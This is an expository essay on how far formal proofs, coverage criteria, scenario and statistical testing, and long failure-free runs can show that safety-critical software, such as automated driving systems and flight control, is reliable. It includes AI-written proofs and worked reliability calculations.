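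For each of 239 fuzz tests, Claude proved that the program finishes normally, with no memory errors or failed internal checks, on every input smaller than 64 megabytes. The proofs apply to programs that run as a single thread on the modelled processor, with a fixed amount of memory. A typical proof is about 600,000 lines long, but hardly anyone needs to read it because Rocq has checked it.

The proofs for 123 libraries took a few weeks, far less effort than the twenty person-years spent on one kernel, but the two results are very different. The seL4 proof covers everything that the kernel's specification requires it to do. Most of the new proofs establish only that a particular test cannot crash, so a library that returns the wrong answer could still satisfy them. Some prove more because the fuzz test itself checks more, for example that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original.

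A fuzz test also uses a library in only one way. Lim and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small invented library that opens a stream of data, reads from it and closes it. The library should limit each read request to the bytes that remain, but it mistakenly limits the request to the total size of the stream. The fuzz test reads once, from the beginning, where the remaining bytes and the total are the same, so a proof that the test never crashes is valid. But if another program requests 40 bytes from a 64-byte stream and then requests 40 more, only 24 are left, and the library reads 16 bytes beyond the end.

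Lim and colleagues propose replacing the fuzz test with a program that turns its input into any legal sequence of calls to the library. A proof about that program would cover every user who follows the library's rules. They have published such programs for 29 libraries. Proofs about them will be harder, because the prover must handle arbitrarily long sequences of calls.

### What cheaper proof leaves unsolved

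Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it hardly matters if an AI model writes nonsense while attempting a proof, because the proof checker will reject it and make the model try again. This is correct for the steps of the proof, so a proof can be trustworthy even if the model that wrote it isn't. But the tools around the checker can have bugs. Ilunga (2026), in *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, showed that Lean, another proof assistant, could display a short, nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as checked. The bug was in how Lean extracts pieces of text, and the central checking code was sound. Lean's developers have fixed the bug, and errors like it are a small worry compared with errors in the specification.

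People still have to read and understand the specification and the model, which can be long. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind project on the messaging app Signal that produced about 6.5 million lines of machine-checked proof. The results depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions that readers have to trust. That is only 0.4% of the length of the proof, but still three times the length of the original seL4 kernel.

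Sometimes the best way to check a specification is to test it. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, describes another part of Anthropic's project, in which the AI model wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python and a proof that the interpreter follows a formal description of the language. The proof started from that description, so it could not show whether the description matched real Python. To check this, the team ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs through both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the rest were known edge cases.

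The models used in these proofs are also simpler than the machines that people use. The 123 libraries are proved for single-threaded programs on RISC-V, whereas a car's main computer runs many programs at once on several processor cores. Other teams are extending the method. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof covering a complete program on x86, the far more complicated type of processor found in most servers. Safety also depends on timing. A braking routine that is proved to always finish with the right answer could still finish two seconds late, so engineers need another analysis to show that it meets its deadline.

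Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, agree with Lim and colleagues that the bottleneck has moved from constructing proofs to deciding what to prove. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to stop saying "formally verified software" and instead state which properties of which program they have proved. Regulators would benefit from doing the same, because "verified" alone could refer to a proof that a library survives one fuzz test or to a proof of everything a kernel does.

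### Proving properties of neural networks

A driverless car's perception software consists largely of neural networks, for which the proofs used on ordinary code are of limited use. An engineer could prove that the program multiplies and adds its numbers correctly, but the proof wouldn't show whether the network can recognize a lorry. The useful proofs are about the trained network's inputs and outputs.

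The most common type of property is robustness. Suppose the network correctly labels a picture x₀ as a stop sign. For a small number ε, the network is robust at x₀ if it gives the same label to every picture x in which no pixel differs from x₀ by more than ε. In symbols, if |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i, then the network's score for "stop sign" on x is higher than its score for any other label.

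Other properties describe what the network should do across a range of situations. The standard example comes from ACAS Xu, an experimental collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers used 45 small neural networks to replace a table of instructions that was too large for an aircraft's computer. Each network takes five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its relative heading and the two speeds) and outputs one of five pieces of advice ("clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn to the left or right). In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford checked ten properties of these networks with a tool called Reluplex. One was that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is close, directly ahead and approaching. They proved many of the properties and found inputs that violated others.

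These tools work with ranges, much as abstract interpretation does. Most units in such a network compute a weighted sum and replace it with zero if it is negative. Suppose a unit computes 2a − b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. The sum must lie between 0.5 and 1.1, so it is never negative and the tool can treat the unit as a plain weighted sum. If the range included both positive and negative values, the tool might have to consider two cases. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 units, which could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Good tools settle most units by calculating tight ranges, and they rule out huge groups of cases at once.

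Since 2020, researchers have compared their tools for verifying neural networks in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Eight teams took part in 2025, with 16 regular sets of problems and nine extended ones (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). The organizers run the tools on cloud computers of equal cost. The 2026 competition, held in Lisbon, aimed to compare how fast the tools are and how large a problem they can handle (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026).

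The networks in the competition have grown from roughly 13,000 parameters each in ACAS Xu to 138 million in VGG-16, an image classifier added to the problem sets in 2022. However, a network's size is a poor guide to what has been proved about it. Some VGG-16 problems allowed only one pixel to change, while others allowed all of them to change. A small enough change leaves few units undecided, so a tool may prove a narrow property of a very large network but fail to prove a broader property of a small one.

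### Why "detects every pedestrian" has no formal specification

Even with better tools, nobody could prove that a car detects every pedestrian, because the theorem would have to cover "every image that contains a pedestrian", and nobody knows how to express that condition in terms of pixel values. Such a definition would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector, so the neural network would be unnecessary. ACAS Xu avoids this problem because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so its designers can define "close and directly ahead" with a few inequalities.

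Robustness is a poor substitute because a proof of it covers only images that are almost identical to one already labelled. If a pedestrian in the image takes one step to the left, many pixels change by far more than the ε that the proof allows, so it no longer applies. Proofs for a million labelled images would still leave out nearly every view that a car will encounter, such as a man carrying a sheet of plywood.

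Another approach is to train a second network to generate realistic images, then prove that the first network behaves safely on every image the second can produce. Sydney Katz and colleagues did this in 2021 for a network that keeps a taxiing aircraft near the centre of the runway. Their theorem is about safety, which is an improvement on theorems about pixels. But it assumes that the generator can produce everything the aircraft's camera might see, which is about as hard to establish as the original claim.

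Engineers can still prove properties of the rest of the car by explicitly assuming a limit on perception errors. Suppose the car travels at 10 metres a second, takes half a second to react and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared. It covers 5 metres before braking and 10 metres while braking. If perception can misjudge distance by up to half a metre, the planning software has to start an emergency stop while a stationary pedestrian still appears to be at least 15.5 metres away. If engineers recalculate this threshold for each speed, they can prove that the software always starts the stop in time, for every speed and distance in the ODD.

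The resulting theorem has the form "if perception reports the pedestrian in time and to within half a metre, and the brakes and road surface perform as assumed, the car will stop". It is valuable because it removes one source of error and gives engineers an exact requirement for the perception software. Engineers can find out how often the software meets that requirement only by measurement, because the answer depends on the cameras, the weather and the people crossing the road.

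## Laboratory, simulation and scenario tests

A test runs the software on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A failed test proves that something is wrong, but passing proves only that the software handled that input in that state. Jackson points out that the software may still mishandle a very similar input, as the unrepaired altitude routine did just above 32,767 feet.

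Testers therefore need some reason to believe that results on the inputs they tried indicate how the software will behave on those they didn't. They can measure how thoroughly the tests exercise the code, or they can choose inputs at random so that the tests form a statistical sample of real use.

### MC/DC on a decision with three conditions

The weakest structural coverage, statement coverage, requires every statement to run at least once. Decision coverage requires every decision, such as the condition of an "if" statement, to come out both true and false. For Level A aircraft software, DO-178C also requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), in which the tests must show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

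Suppose a simplified program allows reverse thrust if the pilot has selected it (A) and either the wheels are spinning (B) or the landing gear is compressed (C). The decision is "A and (B or C)". The three conditions have eight true/false combinations, but four tests are enough for MC/DC.

| Test | A: selected | B: wheels spinning | C: gear compressed | Reverse thrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | Allowed |
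| 2 | False | True | False | Refused |
| 3 | True | False | False | Refused |
| 4 | True | False | True | Allowed |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the outcome changes. Tests 1 and 3 do the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. Tests 1 and 2 would be enough for decision coverage, but a program that did not check the wheels or landing gear would pass both. MC/DC also catches the mistake of typing "and" instead of "or", because the program would then not allow reverse thrust in test 1.

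Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) generally requires at least n + 1 tests for a decision with n conditions, while testing every combination requires 2ⁿ. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, cite avionics code with 36 or more conditions in a single decision. At 100 tests a second, trying every combination of 36 conditions would take about 22 years.

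Under DO-178C, engineers write tests from the requirements, then measure coverage. If the tests leave some code unexercised, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may serve no purpose. Coverage can't reveal a function the programmers forgot to write, because there is no code to exercise. It also can't show that a rule is right. Software that passed all four tests could still block reverse thrust on a wet runway, as the A320's did at Warsaw.

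### Does MC/DC find dangerous faults?

Dupuy and Leveson (2000), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion*, tried MC/DC on about 6,000 lines of software that control the orientation of the scientific satellite HETE-2. They tested the software against its specification and then added tests until they achieved MC/DC. This extra work exposed important errors. For instance, some parts of the program still stored the state of the solar paddles in an outdated format, so the software used the wrong physical data once the paddles were open. Another error crashed the program after a bad magnetometer reading.

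The coverage work took about 40% of the testing time, and nobody checked what other tests could have found in that time. Decision coverage would also have caught the paddle error. Dupuy and Leveson give an example of a problem that only MC/DC could catch, but that problem would have caused no damage.

In *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation*, Gay, Staats and colleagues planted up to 250 faults in each of seven systems from avionics, spaceflight and medicine. They used a tool to generate tests that achieved modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) as far as possible, and compared these with the same amount of random testing. When they checked only the systems' outputs, the MC/DC tests found 19% of the faults in one cockpit display system, while random tests found 36%. In a program for docking a space shuttle, the MC/DC tests found 23% and random tests only 2%, partly because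 random inputs rarely reached much of the code.

A test can exercise a faulty condition without exposing it if other logic stops the wrong value from reaching an output. A stricter form of MC/DC, which requires the effect to reach an output, was better at exposing faults. Gay and colleagues recommend using coverage to supplement tests rather than to generate them, which is close to its intended role in DO-178C. They also tried real faults from an infusion pump, mostly forgotten features and ambiguous requirements, which coverage of existing code is unlikely to reveal.

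Jackson wrote in 2009 that studies had not yet confirmed the benefits of MC/DC. The satellite study is some evidence that MC/DC finds important errors, but neither that study nor the larger comparison measured how often the faults would cause failures in use. Full coverage is a good sign that the testers were careful, but nobody can convert it into a failure rate.

### Statistical testing needs a reliable judge

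Statistical testing estimates the probability of failure in use. Testers draw inputs at random from the operational profile and use the proportion of tests that fail as the estimate. The method also tends to find the faults that matter most, because faults that often cause failures in service also often cause them in tests. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, warn that tests designed to be difficult may mainly uncover very rare faults, like those in Adams's IBM data that would each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation, and that fixing such faults may do little for safety.

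The estimate depends on how accurate the operational profile is, and testers also need a reliable oracle, a way to judge whether each output is correct. Thousands of random tests are too many to check by hand, so a program usually has to check them. A weak oracle can miss most of the failures. Gay and colleagues' MC/DC tests of the cockpit display system found 19% of the faults when the oracle checked only the outputs, but the same tests found 89% when it also checked every internal variable. An oracle that thorough is often too expensive to build.

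An oracle that misses failures makes the software look more reliable than it is. For a reactor protection system, 3,000 demands with no recorded failures would normally support a limit of one failure in 1,000 demands. If the oracle detects only half of all failures, the same result supports a limit of one in 500. Judging a reactor protection system is fairly easy, because it either shuts the reactor down in time or it doesn't. A car collision is also obvious, but it is much harder to write a program that decides whether the car passed a cyclist too closely.

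### Scenarios, tracks, simulators and crash replays

Letting an ADS drive ordinary routes is a form of statistical testing, since the traffic it meets is roughly a random sample from its operational profile. However, serious crashes are so rare that this testing requires an enormous number of miles. Developers therefore also use scenario testing, in which they set up situations the ADS might fail to handle.

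A scenario usually begins as a phrase such as "another car cuts in". Engineers turn it into parameters, such as the gap between the cars and the difference in their speeds, and choose values for each test. They keep these scenarios in databases and often use recorded traffic to make them realistic. For *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the University of Michigan extracted 11,701 cut-ins from a public driving dataset. These records show which combinations of gap and speed occur and how often.

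On a closed track, engineers can test a car with its real sensors, brakes and tyres, using a dummy pedestrian on a low robotic platform that the car can safely drive over. But the work is slow. The Michigan team ran only ten cases with a Tesla using version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving, and the car passed them all. This is weak evidence because, even if the cases had been a random sample, a system that failed a quarter of the time would have about a 6% chance of passing all ten.

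A simulator can run thousands of cases overnight, including ones too dangerous to stage, but it replaces the sensors and the other road users with models. Engineers can also use it to replay real crashes. In 2021 John Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with the company's software. The software avoided every collision when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. However, a replay of human crashes can't reveal the kinds of crash that only an automated car would cause.

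### Why disengagement counts mislead

Companies also test on public roads with a safety driver who can take over. A disengagement is when the driver or the system ends automated driving. California required companies to report safety-related disengagements each year, and commentators used the reports to rank the companies. For 2019, Baidu reported about 18,000 miles per disengagement and Waymo about 13,000. But Baidu's figure came from six disengagements in about 108,000 miles, while Waymo had driven 1.45 million miles.

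Disengagement counts would be a poor way to compare companies even if they all drove the same mileage. A company that tests on difficult streets will have more disengagements than one that stays on quiet roads. So will a company that tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt, although that is the safer way to test, and a company can lower its count by telling them to wait longer. Many disengagements prevent only an awkward stop, while a dangerous mistake that the driver doesn't notice isn't counted. Forecasts made from the counts are fragile too. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of Waymo's disengagements in which the results were sensitive to the choice of statistical model.

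A more useful method is to simulate what would have happened if the driver had not taken over, which separates harmless disengagements from dangerous ones. Waymo did this for 6.1 million miles of supervised driving in Arizona and in 2020 reported 47 collisions and other contacts, 29 of which happened only in simulation. The results depend on how the simulator models other road users' reactions.

### Sampling dangerous situations more often

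Importance sampling uses a simulator to estimate a crash rate without simulating millions of uneventful trips. Let P(x) be the probability of trip x in real traffic, and let I(x) be 1 if the ADS crashes on that trip and 0 otherwise. The crash probability is the sum of P(x)I(x) over all possible trips. A tester can estimate this probability by drawing trips from P and calculating the proportion that end in a crash.

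Suppose the tester instead draws n trips from another distribution, q, in which dangerous trips are more common. Each result now needs a weight, w(x) = P(x)/q(x), and the estimate becomes

(1/n) × [w(x₁)I(x₁) + w(x₂)I(x₂) + … + w(xₙ)I(xₙ)]

If sampling from q makes a kind of trip 1,000 times more common, each crash on such a trip counts for a thousandth as much. This weighting makes the estimate correct on average, provided that every trip on which the car could crash has some chance of being sampled.

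For example, suppose another car cuts in dangerously on one trip in 10,000, and the ADS crashes on 10% of these trips and on no others. Its true crash probability is one in 100,000 trips, so ordinary simulation would need about ten million trips to produce 100 crashes. If the tester puts a dangerous cut-in in half of the simulated trips, each trip with a cut-in has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. 2,000 trips will then include about 1,000 cut-ins and 100 crashes, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0002/2,000, which is again one in 100,000. This gives the same precision with one five-thousandth of the trips.

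The method works less well if the tester is wrong about which trips are dangerous. Suppose the ADS also crashes on one in 100,000 ordinary trips, perhaps because of a man carrying plywood. Its true crash probability is now two in 100,000. There is a 99% chance that the 1,000 ordinary trips in the test include no such crash, and the estimate then stays at about one in 100,000. In the other 1% of tests, a single ordinary crash has a weight of about two and raises the estimate to about 100 in 100,000. The estimate is still correct on average, but almost every tester will get about half the true probability and see no sign of a problem.

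*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies importance sampling to whole drives. At each moment, a model of human driving gives the probability of each action the surrounding drivers might take. The simulator identifies the vehicle most likely to cause a crash and makes its dangerous actions more probable. For each action that vehicle takes, the normal probability is divided by the simulated one, and the product of these ratios is the weight of the drive. If a driver would normally run a red light with probability 0.0001 and the simulator raises this to 0.1, the weight is multiplied by 0.001 when the driver runs the light.

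Shuo Feng and colleagues made this approach well known in *Nature* in 2023. They trained the surrounding vehicles to challenge the car using reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. Their main innovation was to train only on safety-critical moments, because the rest of a drive contains almost no information about crashes. They then drove a real automated car among virtual vehicles on highway and urban test tracks. Evaluating the car this way was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing it in ordinary simulated traffic.

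### The Michigan assessment of October 2026

Feng and several colleagues from the *Nature* study also worked on the Michigan assessment, which combines scenario testing with importance sampling. The team applied both methods to Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system.

The scenario part resembles a driving test and covers 14 skills, such as turning left across traffic. The researchers graded each possible case by how hard the car would have to brake compared with human drivers. They left out trivial cases and those in which a crash was unavoidable, and ran each remaining case three times. The car failed a skill if it collided even once. Autoware passed six of the 14. It hit pedestrians in 79% of the cases where they crossed away from a crosswalk, but none at marked crosswalks.

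For the importance-sampling part, the software drove about 3,500 simulated laps of Mcity, the university's test track, which has roundabouts, traffic lights and an urban main road. The software's estimated crash rate was 3.01 × 10⁻³ per mile, or about one crash every 330 miles. Human drivers in Michigan crash at about a thousandth of that rate.

During these laps, the team also found faults it had not been looking for. In one small roundabout, the car sometimes stopped and stayed stuck after another vehicle edged in, but only when the two were in very specific positions relative to each other. Autoware's developers fixed this after the team reported it.

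The crash rate covers only the software's decisions, because the researchers gave the software the exact positions of all surrounding road users. A car that had to recognize pedestrians from camera images could fail in more ways. Autoware is also a research platform, so its crash rate is weak evidence about commercial driverless cars. The assessment does show that an outside team can measure a high crash rate and find new faults without access to the developer's code.

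I'm less convinced by the confidence levels for individual skills. Liu and colleagues designed the scenario tests to give 95% confidence that a car that passes has the skill. The calculation assumes that a car that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones, but software can fail at one parameter value and work at the next. The roundabout fault in their study appeared only in a narrow range of positions, and a scenario test could easily have missed it.

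### When has a car passed enough scenarios?

Zhao and colleagues object that scenario testing has no sound rule for when to stop and does not estimate the remaining risk. A developer can report that the car passed 100% of the scenarios in a database, but this percentage depends on how the database's creators divided up the possible situations. They could have done so in countless other ways, because driving involves continuous quantities such as speed and distance.

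A raw pass rate depends on the mix of scenarios tested, so it is not an estimate of risk on the road. Suppose a car fails in one in 1,000 dry scenarios and one in 50 wet ones, and 10% of the scenarios it meets on the road are wet. Its overall probability of failure is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.02, or 0.29% per scenario. If the test programme has equal numbers of wet and dry scenarios, the car will fail about 1.05% of the tests. To estimate risk from the test results, the developer has to know how often each condition occurs on the road.

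Scenario testing can be better or worse at finding a fault than random testing, depending on how common the affected type of scenario is in real driving. Suppose 1,000 tests are shared equally among 100 types of scenario, and a fault causes failure in 10% of the cases of one type. The ten tests of that type have a 65% chance of finding the fault, however common the type is. If the type makes up 0.1% of real driving, 1,000 scenarios drawn at random from the operational profile have only about a 10% chance of finding it. If it makes up 20%, they will almost certainly find it.

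Supporters of scenario testing can reply that it has a different purpose. In a framework from the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association, the test is whether an ADS avoids collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and that a competent, careful driver could prevent. This is a sensible minimum requirement, and a car that fails it shouldn't be on the road. But passing does not establish a crash rate, and the test leaves out whatever its developers did not foresee.

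Another reply is to add the missing statistics. Zhao and colleagues accept that scenario tests can support a risk estimate if testers know how common the scenarios are. The Michigan crash rate is an estimate of this kind, and testers can stop once its sampling error is small enough. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose a similar method for individual components, such as a pedestrian detector. They estimate failure separately for each combination of conditions, such as rain at night, and weight each estimate by how often that combination occurs. Engineers can also see which conditions they have hardly tested. These methods answer much of the objection, but their results still depend on the simulator and on the assumed frequencies.

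### Can the simulator be trusted?

The simplest way to check a simulator is to compare its results with real data. The Michigan team's simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, against 3.00 in the state's records. The team had adjusted the rates of human error in the model to reproduce real crash statistics, so the close match shows that the adjustment worked. It is much weaker evidence that the simulator can predict the crash rate of an automated car, which makes different mistakes and may cause people nearby to behave differently.

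Zhao and colleagues suggest testing the same ADS on the road and in simulation, and accepting the simulator only if the two failure rates are close enough. In their hypothetical example, the car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The testers want 95% confidence that the rates are within two percentage points of each other. The data give only 83% confidence, so the simulator fails. After the engineers improve it, the car has 58 near misses in 2,000 simulated scenarios (2.9%), and the simulator narrowly passes.

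This check works for near misses because they happen often enough for their rate to be measured. Fatal crashes are so rare that a small road sample will almost always contain none, so a simulator that wrongly produces none would still match it. Simulated and real rates can also be equal even though different failures cause them. Engineers therefore need other evidence, such as tests of the sensor and braking models against measurements. UN rules also require developers to justify their use of simulation.

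Simulation can't show the effect of a situation that the simulator never generates. Importance sampling doesn't help, because a situation with zero probability in the model never occurs in the test and so produces no result to weight. Suppose a car's simulated crash rate is one per million miles, a third of the human rate in Michigan. If the model omits a situation that the car meets once in 100,000 miles, and the car crashes in half of those encounters, the omission hides five crashes per million miles. The true rate is then six per million miles, twice the human rate. Running the simulator for longer would narrow the estimate around one crash per million miles without correcting the error.

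## How much failure-free operation a low failure rate requires

Real use includes the situations that a simulator's designers overlooked, so the most direct evidence of a low failure rate is a long period of real or realistic operation without a failure.

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate r. The chance that it runs for a time t without failing is e^(−rt). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than r, a tester needs a run so long that a system failing at exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of completing it. This means that e^(−rt) = 0.05, so rt is the natural logarithm of 20, which is very nearly 3. The required run is therefore

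t = 3/r

The rule applies to hours, miles and demands alike. For a reactor protection system that is allowed to fail once in 1,000 demands, it requires 3,000 failure-free demands. If the system fails once during the test, the multiplier rises from 3 to 4.7, and if it fails twice, to 6.3.

Systems that meet the target often don't pass the test. A system with half the target failure rate has only a 22% chance of passing. To have a 90% chance, a system needs a failure rate about 28 times lower than the target.

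### Ten billion hours for a flight-control system

Butler and Finelli consider a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure has to be about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies tested at once, the average wait for the first failure would be 114 years. They add that cost rarely allows more than ten copies, which would make the wait about 114,000 years. For 95% confidence, the 3/r rule requires 30 billion failure-free hours, or about 340 years with 10,000 copies.

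Such a strict target can be meaningful even though nobody can test for it. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) consider the slightly looser aircraft figure of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft with a system that just met this figure would have about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure over 30 years. An airliner has many critical systems, so it is reasonable to require this rate of each one.

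### From 275 million to 11 billion miles

Road deaths are much more frequent than this, but they are still rare over the distances a test fleet drives. *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation study, applied the same reasoning to the American death rate for 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without killing anyone. This would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. The car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components, which would cut the distance to about 64 million miles, but a fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would then have an even chance of passing.

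The 275 million miles is a minimum because it assumes no deaths, and a fleet as safe as human drivers would average three over that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20% takes far more driving. A count of x deaths varies randomly by about √x, so the margin of error at 95% confidence is 1.96√x. This falls to 20% of x only when x reaches 96, and at the human rate 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles.

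Showing that the fleet is safer than human drivers can take longer still, because it requires detecting a difference between two similar rates. Suppose the fleet's true death rate is 20% below the human one. Over 5 billion miles, there would be about 54 deaths at the human rate and 43 at the fleet's, a gap just large enough to be statistically significant. But about half the time, the fleet's count will be above 43 by chance, and the difference will not be significant. An 80% chance of a significant result requires 11 billion miles, or 215 billion if the fleet is only 5% safer.

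Kalra and Paddock made the same calculations for injuries and crashes.

| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (human rate 1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if no such event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
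| Rate below the human one, if it is truly 20% lower (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The required distance depends on how safe the cars must be shown to be. If the public would accept cars up to 20% more deadly than human drivers, and the cars were in fact 20% less deadly, the required distance would fall from 11 billion miles to about 2.8 billion.

Another way to reduce the mileage required is to count crashes instead of deaths. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, a mailing-list reply to the RAND study, points out that seat belts and airbags will prevent many crashes from being fatal whoever is driving. On that view, about a million crash-free miles would be enough, which 100 cars could cover in a year at 10,000 miles each. This is sensible as long as a driverless car's crashes are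 about as deadly as a human driver's. A fleet that avoided almost every car-park bump but occasionally failed to detect a pedestrian at 40 miles an hour would have a low crash rate despite a high death rate.

### Even odds of another run as long

Littlewood and Strigini's 50:50 result for a further failure-free run of the same length applies to an assessor who knows nothing about the system beforehand and so treats every failure rate λ as equally plausible. After a failure-free time t₀, Bayes' theorem gives λ a probability density of t₀e^(−λt₀). Averaging the survival chance e^(−λt) over this density gives the probability of a further time t without failure:

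t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If a system has run for a time t₀ without failure, the chance that it will run for another t₀ without failure is one half. The chance that it will run for another 10t₀ without failure is one in eleven. To be 95% sure that a system will run for the next year without failure, the assessor would need to have watched it run for 19 years without failure.

This result is consistent with the 3/r rule, although it may seem less encouraging. The same density gives a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 3/t₀, so the Bayesian and classical figures agree in this case. A rate of 3/t₀ would still make a failure very likely during another period of length t₀.

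Littlewood and Strigini admit that an assessor with no prior opinion is rather unrealistic, so they also consider one who has some faith in the developers' methods. This assessor wants to conclude that the system has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only 1,000 hours. In their example, the assessor must already put that chance at 46% before the test begins. A thousand hours without failure add only four percentage points, so nearly all the confidence has to come from what the assessor already knew.

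A developer's record of past successes is also limited evidence that the next product will be ultra-reliable. If a method has succeeded on all n previous projects, and the assessor had no earlier opinion of it, the chance that it will succeed on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight ultra-reliable products in a row, the ninth would have a 90% chance of being ultra-reliable. Even this figure assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones and that somebody has confirmed the old ones were ultra-reliable.

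### Extrapolating from repaired bugs

After a program fails, developers usually fix the fault and continue testing, and the time between failures tends to grow. Reliability growth models use this trend to estimate the reliability of the latest version.

These models can work well for modest reliability targets, but the returns from further testing diminish quickly. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command-and-control system. At its 40th failure, after 6,380 units of running time, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units. By the 130th failure, after 74,364 units, the estimate was 1,054 units. Running time had increased nearly twelvefold, but the estimate had increased less than fourfold. The faults that cause failures most often tend to appear first, so each later one takes longer to find and removing it improves reliability less.

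Butler and Finelli applied a growth model to six programs that Nagel and Skrivan had tested. One program, A1, failed on 98% of inputs at the first recorded stage and on 0.08% at the sixth. On the fitted curve, each repair divided the failure rate by about four. To reach the flight-control target of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ failures per input, the testers would have to remove 23 bugs. The 23rd would cause a failure about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, so finding it at ten inputs a second would take 340,000 years. For the other programs, finding the last bug needed to reach the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

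For A1, the growth model therefore reduces the wait from 1.14 million years to about a third of that. Even this reduction holds only if the curve continues unchanged down to failure rates billions of times lower than any in the data.

### Testing faster than real time

A system that handles few inputs in service is much easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month, and each takes a tenth of a second to test, then at the flight-control target failure rate, testing would take only 16 days on average to produce a failure. At one input a day, it would take 1.3 years. But flight-control software handles at least ten inputs a second. Designers also tend to use most of the available computing power, so the software can't run much faster than real time on its own computer.

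Butler and Finelli also tried combining a growth model with fast testing. They assumed a system with one input a minute, a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, and tests that run 1,000 times faster than real time. Using the data from A1, they estimated that finding the last bug that had to be removed to meet that limit would still take 42 years.

That calculation is for a single machine. A thousand emulators, which imitate the system's computer in software, could get through 3 billion hours in about four months if each ran 1,000 times faster than real time. In their 2011 retrospective, Littlewood and Strigini accept that cheap, fast computers have made very long tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the test equipment and the oracle can be trusted. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the oracle cannot recognize the one failure that matters. Adding more emulators won't reduce that chance,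 and if the oracle does have this flaw, the test results provide no evidence about that failure.

### Three programs and a vote

Hardware engineers reach very low failure rates by combining ordinary components that are unlikely to fail together. N-version programming applies this idea to software. Separate teams write programs from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and a voter takes the majority answer.

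Voting among several programs is attractive because each program needs to be tested only to a modest failure rate. Suppose each of three programs fails once in a million runs. Testers can support that claim with three million failure-free runs of each program, which take about five weeks at one run a second. If the failures are independent, the probability that two or more programs fail on the same run is about 3 × 10⁻¹². The chance of a wrong majority during an hour at one run a second is then about 10⁻⁸. Butler and Finelli show that without independence this chance could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻².

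In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published the best-known test of independence, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program for a simple anti-missile system that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and agreed not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random acceptance tests, and each got a different set so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program. The researchers then ran every program on the same million random inputs and compared its 241 results per input with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

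Six of the programs never failed, the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) gives 127 as the number expected if the programs failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

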